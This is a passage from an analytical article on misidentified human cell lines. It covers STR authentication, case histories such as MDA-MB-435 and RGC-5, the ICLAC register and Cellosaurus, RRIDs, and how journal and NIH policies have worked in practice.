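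The company then searched Cellosaurus for lines whose alleles were all, or nearly all, present in the sample. The Masters formula suits this search because it ignores extra alleles, so each component of a mixture can score highly. NCI-H1299 scored 100 percent once the analysts included small peaks that the software had not called, and it accounts for all 11 foreign alleles. A Tanabe search on the original 16-marker profile would have given NCI-H1299 about 68 percent, which is inconclusive under NorthGene's rules.

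### What a match leaves open

An STR profile identifies the donor of a cell line but not the tissue it came from, because all of a donor's tissues have the same profile. If a biopsy of a liver tumour yields only the connective tissue around it, the resulting line will still match the patient, even though it contains no tumour cells.

The primers also work only on human DNA. Two of the six salivary-gland lines, ACCNS and CAC2, produced no human profile, so Phuchareon and colleagues tested the mitochondrial gene COI, which differs between species. They used primers for 12 species, each yielding a product of known length. ACCNS gave the 150-letter product of a mouse and CAC2 the 196-letter product of a rat. A missing profile is an obvious warning, but if mouse cells make up only part of a human culture, the human cells still give a normal profile and nothing looks wrong. Mouse lines need their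 own set of markers, which Almeida, Dakic and colleagues tested in *Interlaboratory study to validate a STR profiling method for intraspecies identification* (2019).

A DNA profile is also of little use without a reference profile to compare it with. Ralston and Haskayne report that 5.5 percent of the samples sent to NorthGene for authentication in 2024, and 7 percent of those sent in 2025, had no public reference profile. Some cell suppliers keep their profiles private, and others have never made any.

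The most serious gap in DNA profiling is that a line may already have been misidentified when its reference profile was made. Leonard Hayflick's amnion line, WISH, is actually HeLa, so a culture that matches the published WISH profile is HeLa too. A database search would reveal this because the profile would also match HeLa. But if the contaminant's profile isn't in any database, a search can't detect the original error. The remedy is to test the new line against the donor's tissue, and the written standard recommends comparing a fresh sample from the donor, the biopsy and the culture.

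Few people check cells against the tissue they came from. NorthGene received 32 samples of primary cells (cells recently taken from tissue) in 2024 and 2025, and 28 came with nothing to compare them with. Customers supplied biopsy material for the other four, and most of those did not match. Four samples are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result is not reassuring. The founders of KUSp did check their line, comparing it with both the primary tumour and a lymph-node metastasis.

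### How often testing finds a false line

Most available rates describe samples that people chose to send to a laboratory, so they depend heavily on who sent them. The German collection's tests of leukaemia and lymphoma lines are among the more useful. About one in six second-hand lines in those tests was false. Souren and colleagues report that the lines came from 290 laboratories in 23 countries.

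The highest rates of false cell lines come from China. A Chinese laboratory profiled 380 samples from 113 sources and found a quarter of the samples false. *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines* dates this testing to 2009–2013. Of the 69 samples of lines established in China, 59 (86 percent) were false, and nearly all of those 59 were HeLa or a hybrid of HeLa and an unknown cell.

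The 59 samples represent only 30 distinct lines, so some original errors were counted several times. They also make up most of the false samples, which were a quarter of the 380 tested, or about 95. That leaves about 36 false samples among the other 311, or 12 percent, which is in the same range as the German figures. Chinese laboratories were apparently not much worse than others at handling foreign lines, but the local lines had been misidentified at or near the start and then spread.

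Researchers kept using these lines after they were exposed. Between 2018 and 2021, three to six years after the results came out, the supposed stomach line BGC-823 and the supposed liver lines L-02 and SMMC-7721 each appeared 15 times in manuscripts submitted to the *International Journal of Cancer*. Souren and colleagues also cite a misidentification rate of 24 percent for samples tested in China in 2019. The testers described this as an improvement on other recent surveys, but it was mostly because companies sent in more samples. The rate among samples from Chinese hospitals was still about 45 percent.

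The most recent figures come from NorthGene, which authenticated 1,328 continuous human lines in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, it found that 4.7 percent were misidentified and another 1.8 percent were contaminated with a second human line. In 2025, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6 percent. The total fell from 6.5 to 4.0 percent, which is weak evidence of improvement given the sample size.

Ralston and Haskayne acknowledge that these numbers are biased in both directions. Customers who routinely pay for authentication are probably more careful than average, which lowers the rate, but some may send a culture because they already doubt it, which raises the rate. Most samples came from western Europe. Nobody can measure the rate among untested cultures, but Ralston and Haskayne think laboratories that never test probably do significantly worse, and the German second-hand lines suggest they are right.

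None of the lines that failed at NorthGene was on ICLAC's register, so the mix-ups had probably happened in the customers' own laboratories. This is partly because a culture fails the test if it differs from its reference profile, and a line that was false from the beginning can match its own false profile. Such failure rates mainly measure recent accidents rather than the share of research cultures whose names are wrong.

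### MDA-MB-435: breast cancer or melanoma?

Relda Cailleau's laboratory at the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston started the MDA-MB-435 cell line in January 1976 with cells from a 31-year-old woman with metastatic breast cancer. The line grew fast and spread through the bodies of mice, so it became a popular model of how breast cancer spreads. In 1992 the US National Cancer Institute added it to its panel of 60 tumour lines for screening drugs.

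The first sign of trouble came in 2000, when Douglas Ross and colleagues measured the activity of thousands of genes across the panel's 60 lines and found that MDA-MB-435 resembled the melanoma lines rather than the other breast cancer lines. The National Cancer Institute's *Cell Line Identity Update* describes two later studies. A 2002 study could not detect breast-specific genes in the cells but did find the genes of melanocytes, the pigment cells from which melanomas arise. In 2005 a genome-wide comparison showed that the line came from the same person as M14, a melanoma line founded in Los Angeles.

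In *Common origins of MDA-MB-435 cells from various sources*, Rae, Ramus and colleagues compared stocks from different laboratories and found them almost identical. This ruled out one bad vial at the Institute as the explanation. By 2007 James Rae was arguing that all available MDA-MB-435 was M14.

The older of the two arguments for MDA-MB-435 as a breast cancer line was based on how the cells behave. Researchers at MD Anderson reported that the cells made breast-specific proteins and could be induced to secrete milk lipids, according to The Scientist's *A case of mistaken identity*. They attributed the melanoma-like features to genetic instability, which can make tumour cells switch on genes from another tissue. Pfeffer (2011), in *Are MDA-MB435 cells mammary carcinoma cells or melanoma cells?*, added that 18 percent of human breast cancers express melanoma markers. As late as 2013, *Density-dependent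 lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* reported that the activity of one melanoma gene roughly doubled when the cells were crowded.

This is a fair objection to the gene-activity evidence, but it applies equally to the defenders' own evidence. If a breast cancer can make melanoma proteins, a melanoma may be able to make breast proteins, and neither finding shows which patient the cells came from. The objection also doesn't explain why the DNA matches M14.

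Ann Chambers of the University of Western Ontario made a better argument in 2009. She accepted that the two lines were identical and asked which one was mislabeled. M14 supposedly came from a man and MDA-MB-435 from a woman, and the cells had two X chromosomes. Dimond, writing in the trade press, reports Chambers's conclusion that both were really the breast cancer line, which would mean that M14 had been overgrown. An STR profile could not refute her, because it can show that two cultures share a donor but not which label is correct.

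Surviving frozen samples from the M14 patient settled the matter. Korch, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435*, traced them to a repository that the line's founder, Donald Morton, had helped set up. It held two vials of M14 dated 2 December 1975, seven weeks before anyone cultured MDA-MB-435. It also held the patient's serum from December 1973 and ML14, a separate line made from the patient's white blood cells.

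DNA from the serum, which came from a man with melanoma, matched ML14 at 95 percent, the 1975 M14 cells at 93 percent and MDA-MB-435 at 87 percent. It matched a sample of the variant MDA-MB-435S, which Cailleau had deposited in 1982, at 85 percent. Of that sample's 24 alleles, 23 were in the serum. The breast cancer line cannot have contaminated the serum or the vials frozen before the line existed.

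Korch and colleagues also explained the two X chromosomes. The serum and ML14 both had the normal male X and Y. M14 had lost most of its Y, but coloured probes showed a remaining piece attached to chromosome 22, and MDA-MB-435S had the same unusual join. The M14 cells had only one allele at every X-chromosome marker they tested, so the second X was probably a duplicate of the first. Loss of the Y is common. In a survey of 1,843 human lines that Korch and colleagues cite, 331 with a male donor on record appeared female on the standard test.

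The mix-up probably happened before 1982. Both founders co-authored a paper accepted in May 1979, so each may have had the other's cells. According to Cailleau's deposit record, the culture resembled the original tumour until a faster-growing, spindle-shaped cell emerged. Korch and colleagues think this was M14 replacing the original cells. The change fits contamination well, but a tumour line might also change this way as it evolves.

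The National Cancer Institute reclassified the line as melanoma, although a note from August 2009 called its place in the panel "a topic for discussion" because of Chambers's paper. Of 221 papers from 2013 to 2016 with MDA-MB-435 in the title or abstract, 123 still described it as a breast line. By July 2017, other papers had cited Chambers's letter 159 times. Korch and colleagues suspect that the unresolved dispute helped keep the line in use. This seems likely, since an author could cite a respectable paper for either view. The line remained in use after 2017 and appeared six times in the manuscripts that Souren and colleagues examined.

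Another line in the same panel was easier to correct. It was drug-resistant and supposedly made from the breast cancer line MCF-7, but it failed to match MCF-7 in 1998, and the Institute renamed it NCI/ADR-RES. Later tests matched it to the ovarian line OVCAR-8 at 13 of 14 markers, and the mismatch at the other marker was consistent with a lost allele. Dimond writes that Mordechai Liscovitch and Dana Ravid, who published fingerprints of the line in 2007, estimated that about 300 papers had treated it as breast cancer. They withdrew one of their own papers.

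### RGC-5: a rat line made of mouse cells

Glaucoma destroys retinal ganglion cells, the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. These cells are hard to study because they do not divide, so researchers were eager to have RGC-5, which a Texas laboratory announced in 2001 as a continuous line of rat ganglion cells. Most users knew of no other ganglion cell line.

Ganglion cells are sensitive to glutamate, which is toxic to them in large amounts, but published results increasingly showed that RGC-5 cells resisted it. Van Bergen, Wood and colleagues therefore sequenced some of the line's DNA and reported in *Recharacterization of the RGC-5 retinal ganglion cell line* (2009) that the cells were from a mouse.

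For four years this had a limited effect. The journal *Molecular Vision* told authors that anyone using RGC-5 to study ganglion cells must show that the cells came from a rat and made ganglion-cell proteins. The rule was sensible in principle, and the cells that Van Bergen and colleagues had correctly described could not have met it. Yet in 2013 the same journal published *The neuroprotective effect of resveratrol on retinal ganglion cells*, which used RGC-5 as ganglion cells. Its methods section describes staining for ganglion-cell proteins and sequencing part of a gene that Van Bergen's team had also examined.

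In August 2013, several of the scientists who had developed RGC-5 published the decisive investigation (Krishnamoorthy, Clark and colleagues, *A forensic path to RGC-5 cell line identification*). They concluded that RGC-5 was 661W, a line of mouse photoreceptors, the cells that detect light. 661W had been in the laboratory when they were developing RGC-5. ICLAC's *RGC-5 is not rat retinal ganglion* explains that RGC-5 also contained a viral gene expected in 661W but not in RGC-5, because the developers had used a different virus to make their cells divide.

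Frozen stocks from as early as the second passage (the second transfer to a new flask) were already 661W. In *On authentication of cell lines*, Boatright, Cammarata and colleagues (2013) commended the founders and wrote that the real RGC-5 might never have existed outside the laboratory that made it. They counted at least 230 papers based on the line, 18 of them in *Molecular Vision*, which they edited. From then on, the journal would reject without review any new manuscript containing RGC-5 data. David Beebe, the editor of another eye journal, wanted results from any cell line confirmed in fresh tissue or living animals before publication, according to EURETINA, a society of retina specialists.

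A retraction notice for the 2001 paper also appeared, which is unusual for a cell line. But Hurst, Attrodt and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study from the Past*, observe that journals that refused new RGC-5 work did not retract the old. They also counted 52 papers that used the line between August 2013 and November 2015, and 37 still treated it as retinal ganglion cells. Some were presumably in preparation before the news, though that excuse is weaker for papers from late 2015. One laboratory that had received its cells as RGC-5 handled the problem well, testing them again and publishing them as 661W in *Exposure to the complement C5b-9 complex sensitizes 661W photoreceptor cells*.

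Hurst and colleagues do not accept that RGC-5 and 661W are the same line. Their RGC-5 cells had 55 to 59 chromosomes and a single X, while their 661W cells had 60 to 64 and both an X and a Y. RGC-5 also survived treatment with a drug that killed 661W, and made more of a protein typical of nerve cells. These differences are real, but they are weak evidence of separate origins, because the RGC-5 cells were at passage 6 and the 661W cells at passage 80, and chromosome numbers drift in culture. Hurst and colleagues also report that no two of their 661W cells had quite the same chromosomes. Comparing STR profiles with mouse markers would be a better test.

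Hurst and colleagues agree that RGC-5 is from a mouse, so it cannot be the rat line that the 2001 paper described. This makes the dispute less important than it may seem. Their point about the old papers is stronger, because some of those papers also reported confirmation in living animals.

Another defence accepts that RGC-5 is 661W but reinterprets what kind of cell 661W is. *661W is a retinal ganglion precursor-like cell line* found markers of both ganglion cells and photoreceptors in 661W, found the same markers in RGC-5, and proposed using the cells to study glaucoma after all. This at least uses the cells' correct name and makes a claim that others can test. It also undercuts the argument of Hurst and colleagues, which depends on the two lines behaving differently. An undated Creative Biolabs catalogue page, *Mouse Retinal Ganglion Cell Line RGC-5*, gives the correct species but still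 describes the cells as retinal ganglion cells.

### The oesophageal lines behind two clinical trials

Oesophageal adenocarcinoma had few cell lines, and a group in Rotterdam kept checking them. In 2000 Wijnhoven, Tilanus and colleagues showed that *Human oesophageal adenocarcinoma cell lines JROECL 47 and JROECL 50 are admixtures* of a colon cancer line. In 2007 *Mistaken identity of widely used esophageal adenocarcinoma cell line TE-7*, by Boonstra, van der Velden and colleagues, showed that TE-7 was a squamous carcinoma line, from a different type of oesophageal cancer, and had the same genotype as four other lines in its series. Cultures of TE-7 from five countries matched one another, so simply comparing stocks between laboratories would have suggested that the line was correctly identified.

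The group then set out to check every adenocarcinoma line it could. For 13 of the 14 that existed, the founders helped it find the patients' original tumour tissue in hospital archives. Comparing a line with its source tumour directly measures errors made when the line was founded, but most founders never do it. Three of the 13 lines did not match. Boonstra, van Marion and colleagues (2010), in *Verification and unmasking of widely used human esophageal adenocarcinoma cell lines*, identified SEG-1 as a lung cancer, BIC-1 as a colorectal cancer and SK-GT-5 as a stomach cancer. SEG-1 and BIC-1 were by far the most used lines in the field.

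Winand Dinjens, who led the work, told Akst in *Cancer lines contaminated* that the most likely causes were early mislabelling and contamination while the founders were still deriving the lines.

Work with the false lines had contributed to more than 100 papers, at least three National Institutes of Health grants and 11 US patents. It had also helped to justify two clinical trials. One, based partly on preclinical work with SEG-1, tested sorafenib, a drug already on the market for liver and kidney cancer. The other tested a drug against telomerase, an enzyme that helps tumour cells keep dividing.

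Ezra Cohen, who ran the sorafenib trial, learned of the problem a few months before publication and did not suspend the study. He told Akst that the trial had not been based solely on one line. It later closed for other reasons, including slow recruitment. In an editorial that Dimond quotes, Robert Shoemaker of the National Cancer Institute thought the error might matter if SEG-1's sensitivity to sorafenib was peculiar to that line or to lung cancer. But he expected that genuine oesophageal lines might well respond too, since many tumours depend on the same signalling pathway. He saw even less of a problem for the telomerase drug, because nearly all cancers have the enzyme.

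These replies are reasonable, and it would be wrong to say that patients took a drug only because of a mislabelled flask. But the replies were made after the fact. Shoemaker's expectation about sorafenib was a prediction, and testing it meant giving the drug to the verified cells.

That was possible because the Rotterdam group could offer authentic replacements, which users of MDA-MB-435 and RGC-5 never had. Ten lines had matched their donors' tumours, and Public Health England's *Oesophageal cell lines* lists nine of them as deposited in the European collection with their genotypes. A laboratory that gave up SEG-1 could order a genuine oesophageal adenocarcinoma line instead. No one seems to have publicly defended the false lines as some did MDA-MB-435.

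It is less certain whether researchers stopped using them, as there seems to be no count of later papers on SEG-1 or BIC-1. At least some researchers took the verification seriously. In 2016, *Whole-genome sequencing of nine esophageal adenocarcinoma cell lines* included a table showing whether each line's origin had been verified. One of the verified lines, JH-EsoAd1, was still not available from any cell bank, so the researchers had to get it as a gift from a colleague.

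## 2004 to 2026: registers, identifiers and journal rules

According to Nardone, a commercial laboratory in the early 2000s would profile a human cell line for a few hundred dollars. But in 2004 Gertrude Buehring and two colleagues reported that only a third of the 483 mammalian cell researchers they surveyed tested their lines for identity. Nine percent were unknowingly using HeLa under another name, and about a third of the lines in use had come from another laboratory rather than a cell bank.

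Eleven years later, 446 members of more than 20 research societies and other organisations answered an online survey by the Global Biological Standards Institute in Washington. Lab Manager's *GBSI's Cell Authentication Survey Shows Little Progress in a Decade* (2015) reports that 52 percent of respondents never authenticated their cells or tested the cells' species, and 74 percent never used STR profiling. In the same survey, 73 percent rated themselves expert or above average at cell culture.

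The share of respondents who tested their cell lines at all seems to have risen from 33 to 48 percent, but the later figure includes tests that only identify the species. Only 26 percent had ever used the method that can tell one person's cells from another's, so whether this was progress depends on which tests count. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and people who answer a survey about cell culture are probably more careful than average.

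The most common reasons for not testing were cost (61 percent), time (53 percent) and delays to research (35 percent). About a quarter chose "I don't see the necessity; I am careful", although even a careful laboratory can receive cells that are already misidentified. The head of the laboratory was unaware of the issue or ignored it, according to 22 percent.

Cost is a weaker reason for not testing cell lines than it appears. *Authentication: A Standard Problem or a Problem of Standards?* (2016) says the price of a test compares favourably with that of a small tube of antibody, though it grants that testing a large panel of lines can become expensive and that doing nothing is always cheaper. Grants seldom included money for checking materials. Ralston and Haskayne cite a model in which STR testing returns over 3,200 percent in five years. Presumably most of that return comes from avoiding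 wasted experiments on false cells. But a laboratory that never tests sees only the fee, because it doesn't find out that it wasted experiments.

### Nardone's appeal

Leonard Freedman, the institute's president, said in 2015 that failure to authenticate was "still not an impediment to publication or to obtaining research funding". Roland Nardone, a retired professor at the Catholic University of America, had been trying to change this for ten years. He wrote a white paper in October 2005 and published it in a journal in 2007. He wanted funders to make authentication a condition of every grant, and journals to make it a condition of publication.

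Both ideas had precedents. Nardone pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration already required authentication before it approved a product, and that several journals made authors specify two methods of testing for mycoplasma. The boards of three scientific societies endorsed the white paper, and five major cell banks supported his call for action.

In July 2007, Nardone and a group of cell culture experts sent an open letter to Michael Leavitt, the US health secretary. PHE Culture Collections' *Nardone open letter* quotes the letter's main demand as "no authentication/no grant". *Recommendation of short tandem repeat profiling for authenticating human cell lines* (Barallon, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) lists Gartler among the signatories, more than forty years after his talk at Bedford. In November 2007, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a notice calling for diligence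 and more careful peer review, but did not make testing a condition of funding.

The editors of the *International Journal of Cancer* took up the other half of the proposal by trying to form a group of leading journals and funders that would all require authentication, so that authors could not avoid the rule by going elsewhere. Souren and colleagues report that those the editors approached declined, saying that authors and reviewers were responsible for keeping false cell lines out of print.

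This has some merit because editors cannot inspect a laboratory's frozen cells, but neither can reviewers. A reviewer might recognise a notorious name like Chang Liver, but could not tell from a manuscript that a culture had become contaminated in the authors' own laboratory. In practice, the refusal left authors to check their own cell lines, as they had been since 1966.

Drug manufacturing offered some evidence that compulsory checks work. Regulators require companies to establish the identity of the cells they use in production, and Barallon and colleagues mention a relatively low rate of misidentification in the industry. They attribute this partly to regulation, though companies also stand to lose a lot of money from a bad cell culture.

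### The register, the standard and Cellosaurus

In 2005, anyone who wanted to look up a suspect cell line had to search four decades of papers. Amanda Capes-Davis and Ian Freshney collected the known cases into one list, which they and nine colleagues published in 2010. ICLAC, which formed in 2012, took over the list and turned it into the register.

Anyone can report a line through ICLAC's website. The committee then reviews the line's origin and test results, using publications, cell banks' websites, Cellosaurus and information from contributors. *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* (Weiskirchen, 2026) describes how the register's spreadsheet is organised. One sheet lists the lines with no known authentic stock, which nobody should use as a model of the supposed tissue. Another lists lines for which authentic stock exists but false stocks also circulate,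 and gives sources and catalogue numbers for the authentic cells. A separate sheet holds lines that ICLAC withdrew from the register after re-examining the evidence and finding that they were not misidentified.

Nelson-Rees had offered no such procedure to the founders of cell lines. The register also records where someone reported a misidentification but does not blame any person or institution, which avoids one of the grievances against the "hit list".

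In an article that SIVB, the Society for In Vitro Biology, published about 2014, Capes-Davis counted 472 lines in the register. It had 576 lines in June 2021 and 608 in February 2026, so it grew by roughly 15 lines a year at first and then by about seven. Growth may have slowed because fewer errors remain to be found, or because ICLAC's members are volunteers who depend on others to test lines and report errors. In 84 cases, ICLAC knows that a line is false but not what the cells are. Weiskirchen also warns that some entries are based on extensive DNA and chromosome work and others on much less.

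Copies of the register go out of date. Weiskirchen, Almeida and Chaqour (2025) printed a table of the names from version 13 in *Cell line authentication and validation is a key requirement* and described the table as continuously updated. Two of the three are members of ICLAC, and one chairs it. Version 14 came out eight months later, but the printed table still has the version 13 names.

A testing rule also needs an agreed definition of a pass. John Masters and Nardone proposed a written standard in 2008, and a working group from cell banks, industry, universities and government started drafting it the next year. The American National Standards Institute, which approves voluntary US standards, published it in 2012. It established STR profiling as the method for human cells and set out how to run the test and judge a match. The 2021 revision has detailed protocols, from extracting the DNA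 to checking data quality, and advice on hard cases where a tumour line has lost or gained variants. Researchers have to follow the standard only if a journal, funder or employer requires it.

Cellosaurus, which Amos Bairoch's team at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics started in 2012, covers far more lines than the register because it includes lines not known to be misidentified. Weiskirchen and colleagues give its size in April 2025 as 163,868 lines, 121,295 of them human. Cellosaurus takes its warnings about misidentified lines from ICLAC and adds others, such as warnings about lines whose donor is recorded correctly but whose disease is not. Since 2019, users have been able to compare a new STR profile with those on file using its search tool, CLASTR.

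In March 2022, Cellosaurus had profiles for more than 8,000 human lines out of over 102,000. Popular lines are much more likely to have one, so the gap matters less than the ratio suggests, but a missing profile can delay the discovery of an error. Souren and colleagues give the example of SPC-A1, supposedly a lung cancer line. Its profile matched nothing on file when the journal's staff first searched for it. Two years later they searched again and found that the cells were a liver cancer line called MHCC97-H, whose profile had been added since the first search.

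### Identifiers that lead authors to a warning

A register helps only those who consult it, and a researcher who has used a line for ten years has little reason to. Research Resource Identifiers (RRIDs) give authors another reason to visit the database. A journal asks for a code for each cell line, such as CVCL_0030 for HeLa, and the author has to find the line's entry to get it. If the line is on the problem list, the entry carries a warning.

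Bandrowski (2022), in *A decade of GigaScience*, traces Research Resource Identifiers (RRIDs) to a 2012 meeting at which 25 journal editors discussed papers that did not properly identify their materials, especially antibodies. Catching false cell lines was not the original purpose. A trial planned for three months began in February 2014 and continued past its planned end. Cellosaurus joined in 2016 because editors at *Cell* and an NIH official hoped to alert authors to problems before they published. By 2022, more than 1,000 journals had mentioned RRIDs in their instructions or required them.

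An author can avoid the warning by copying the code from another paper. The database entry also describes only the named line in general, so it cannot show whether cells were mixed up in the author's own incubator.

### The NIH asks for a plan

NIH (2015) went further than the agency's 2007 notice, requiring most applications from January 2016 to include a short plan for ensuring the identity and validity of key materials, including cell lines. Reviewers comment on the plan, and the applicant has to answer any questions before receiving the money.

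However, the plan does not count towards the score. Indiana CTSI's *Guidance for Reviewers Rigor and Transparency SRF* (2025) tells reviewers to discuss it after final scoring and says that their comments should not affect the scores. It also says that the plan should be a page or less and should not contain any authentication data. Souren and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they list the NIH among funders that require proof of authentication with the application.

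The NIH has some reason to ask for a plan, because a certificate from the day of the application would be little evidence about the cells in use three years later. It could instead ask for certificates with the progress reports, but the 2015 rules require only that those reports address rigour in general. In 2016, according to *Authentication*, the Prostate Cancer Foundation was the only funder that required its researchers to follow best practice on cell lines.

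### What the *International Journal of Cancer* found

After failing to find partners, the *International Journal of Cancer* (*IJC*) started asking for authentication in 2010. *Nature*, Cell Press and other publishers later adopted policies, but Souren and colleagues, several of whom work for *IJC*, describe these as less strict. The main difference is that a trained staff member at *IJC* reads the authentication documents before peer review.

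For every continuous human cell line, authors have to supply an authentication report that is no more than three years old (the limit was four years until May 2019). The report should include the electropherogram, the trace of peaks from which the laboratory reads the STR numbers. For recently bought cells, the journal also accepts an invoice from a supplier that checks its own stock, such as ATCC. Since May 2019, authors have had to state each cell line's RRID and supplier in the paper itself.

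Between July 2018 and June 2021, the journal considered 747 manuscripts with original data on 4,138 human lines. About 65 percent of the manuscripts arrived without valid documents, and the staff sent them back. They eventually obtained valid documents for 3,091 lines, or 75 percent. Using these documents and Cellosaurus, they identified 216 false lines, 5.2 percent of the total. This is a minimum, because they could only look up the names of the remaining lines. Stomach cancer had the highest share of false lines, at a quarter, followed by liver cancer at 16 percent.

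Of the 216 false lines, Cellosaurus lists 126 (58 percent) as false with no authentic stock. Any journal could find lines like these by typing names into this free database. The other 90 were not on that list, and only test results revealed them. A search when the manuscript arrived might have found slightly fewer than 126. Souren and colleagues write that these lines are "now" known to be false, so some may have been added later.

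Reading the documents was also necessary, because authors often misinterpreted their own STR results. A journal that accepts a statement such as "all lines were authenticated" will miss these errors.

The staff found no cell-line problem in 77 percent of the manuscripts. Another 5.5 percent needed only a clarification, for example that two lines came from the same patient. Problems were moderate in 9.8 percent, which usually meant removing or renaming one line. The remaining 7.6 percent had severe problems, with at least two lines to remove or much of the data affected. The journal rejected 35 manuscripts for these reasons.

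Six of the 35 came with obviously falsified documents. Some authors had relabelled the peaks on an electropherogram. Others sent invoices for false lines supposedly bought from ATCC, which does not sell those lines. Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, also invent certificates or reuse parts of real ones. Souren and colleagues advise authors not to publish their electropherograms, so that paper mills cannot copy them. This makes sense for a journal that checks the originals, but it prevents readers from checking the electropherograms.

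Even genuine invoices could be for misidentified cells. Several Chinese cell banks and companies were selling HeLa as stomach or liver cancer lines, sometimes with misleading authentication reports. The journal had accepted these suppliers' invoices and published the resulting papers, which it was correcting in 2022. It now also asks for a valid certificate when it has doubts about the supplier.

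### Where the rejected papers went

Souren and colleagues followed up 63 manuscripts with serious cell-line problems that the journal had rejected between July 2018 and December 2020. In every case, the journal had told the authors what was wrong.

| Outcome | Manuscripts | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in another journal | 50 | 79% |
| Published with the false lines' data still included | 45 | 71% |
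| Published with data from a known false line that has no authentic stock | 32 | 51% |
| Data from such a line given another line's name | 5 | 8% |

The 32 are the clearest cases, because if a line has no authentic stock, the authors cannot have switched to real cells before trying the next journal. The five renamed cases look worse, because the authors evidently understood the objection and hid the line instead of removing it. One manuscript of this kind came back to the *International Journal of Cancer*.

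So rejecting the manuscripts kept the false data out of the journal, but it kept them out of print altogether in at most 18 of 63 cases, and some of the 13 unpublished manuscripts may have appeared later. The rule probably did more good for manuscripts with moderate problems, which researchers could save by dropping one cell line. Nobody has tracked how many did so and how many submitted to another journal instead.

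The common rule that the editors proposed after Nardone's appeal would have stopped authors from avoiding a request for documents by moving to another participating journal, which would have asked for the same ones. As it is, data-protection rules prevent the *International Journal of Cancer* from telling other journals which authors to look out for. It can refuse new work from authors who knowingly published false data, and it offers other editors general instructions for finding such papers.

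### Did RRIDs reduce the use of false lines?

Reading certificates takes trained staff, whereas asking for an RRID takes a journal almost no effort, so it would help if RRIDs kept many problematic cell lines out of papers. Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019) ran the main test of this in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*.

Researchers used software to find the names of cell lines in the methods sections of nearly two million open-access papers, and compared them with Cellosaurus's list of problematic lines. Of 305,161 names, 8.7 percent were on the list, and 16.1 percent of the papers that named cell lines included at least one listed line. In 634 papers that gave RRIDs, 50 of 1,502 lines (3.3 percent) were on the list.

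At the general rate, about 130 of the 1,502 lines would be problematic. But Babic and colleagues identified lines by code in the RRID papers and by name in the others, and names are ambiguous. The 8.7 percent comes from a method that ignores spaces and hyphens, so "CF1" counts as "CF-1". When they accepted only exact matches, the general rate for 2016 to 2018 was 5.25 percent. At that rate, 79 lines would be problematic, and the shortfall is 29 lines instead of 80. The shortfall is still statistically significant by their calculation, which treats each line as independent even though several often come from the same paper.

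A paper can also use a listed cell line properly. Babic and colleagues read the context of all 50 cases. One was a mistyped code. Thirteen were SH-SY5Y, a line with some false stocks, and 11 of those 13 papers had used cells from a bank with authentic stock. They concluded that only about ten of the 50 needed a closer look. They could not check the context of the 26,418 matches in the general literature, so nobody knows whether the gap in serious misuse between the groups is larger or smaller than the gap in the headline figures.

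The larger doubt is whether using RRIDs causes authors to use fewer false lines. Authors who look up an identifier may also buy from cell banks and test their cultures, and they would have used fewer false lines anyway. Babic and colleagues tested a related possibility, that RRIDs are more common in better journals. They calculated how often papers in the journals that had published the RRID papers used problematic lines in general. The weighted average was 17.1 percent, slightly worse than the overall 16.1 percent. This is good evidence against the journal explanation, although eight of the 88 journals had no data. It does not address differences between authors who publish in the same journal.

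Published papers aren't enough to answer that question, because they don't show whether anyone saw a warning and stopped using a cell line. A study would have to compare manuscripts before and after the request for RRIDs, or have a journal request RRIDs from a randomly chosen half of its authors.

The *International Journal of Cancer* provides some indirect evidence. It required RRIDs for roughly the last two years of its three-year count, yet Cellosaurus lists more than half of the false lines the journal found. Some authors evidently either did not look up the names or used the lines anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the first ten months came before the requirement, and Souren and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two periods.

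Some authors must have seen a warning and acted on it, and the lookup takes little enough effort to be worth requiring even if few did. But the 2019 study does not show how much of the difference is due to them. Bandrowski, who co-wrote the study and heads the company behind the RRID portal, goes further, writing that RRIDs "dramatically reduce" the use of problematic materials and that the rate for cell lines was 66 percent lower. The published figures give 62 percent, or 37 percent with exact matching, and "reduce" assumes that RRIDs caused the difference.

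### Before and after 2012

Babic and colleagues also used the two million papers to check whether the share of problematic lines fell after 2012, when the standard came out and ICLAC formed. The share rose from 1997 to 2012 and fell from 2013 to 2018. With exact matching, a straight line fitted to each period had an $R^2$ of 0.65 for the rise and 0.48 for the fall, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no trend.

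The evidence for the rise is fairly strong because it rests on 16 yearly figures. The evidence for the fall is weaker because there are only six, and the last covers just part of a year. Random variation around a constant rate would produce an $R^2$ of 0.48 or more in six yearly figures about one time in eight, so Babic and colleagues rightly call the decline a possible trend. Even if the decline is real, the standard, the committee, the new journal policies and the NIH rules all arrived within a few years of one another, and the yearly totals cannot show how much each contributed.

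### Compliance in recent years

*The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* ranks journals by the share of their cell-line papers in 2019 that reported authentication or a check for contamination. The four highest were *eLife* (71 percent), *Nature Microbiology* (64 percent), *Oncogene* (54 percent) and the *Journal of Cell Science* (52 percent). The measure relies on authors' reports that the checks were done, and it counts a mycoplasma test as a pass even though that test does not show whose cells they are.

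The rules have continued to spread since then, recently to the *Journal of Cell Communication and Signaling*. In a 2025 editorial, Weiskirchen and colleagues say that authors must give each line's species, sex, tissue, name, RRID, supplier and date of arrival, and describe how they authenticated it. An author who does not know some of this must say so and justify using the line. This is more honest than leaving a gap, but it also lets the journal publish papers on untested cells.

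There is less evidence that researchers' habits have changed. ICLAC's *Institutional Best Lab Practices Cell Line Authentication* (2023) still names infrequent authentication as a major reason why biomedical results fail to replicate. ICLAC campaigns for testing, and it presents no new survey with this judgement. Neither the 2025 editorial nor Weiskirchen's 2026 article on the register reports how many authors comply. Weiskirchen and colleagues do cite a 2024 study in which Oste and others examined cancer papers that name unknown or unverifiable cell lines. If a line is in no database, a lookup cannot show whether it is misidentified.

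Employers may have more influence than journals, which receive the work only when it is finished. MD Anderson in Houston, where Cailleau established MDA-MB-435, requires its researchers to authenticate their cell lines once a year. Souren and colleagues noticed that authors were more likely to have tested their cells if their institution had its own testing facility. These institutions may attract or train more careful people, but an in-house service also removes most of the delay that respondents complained about in 2015.

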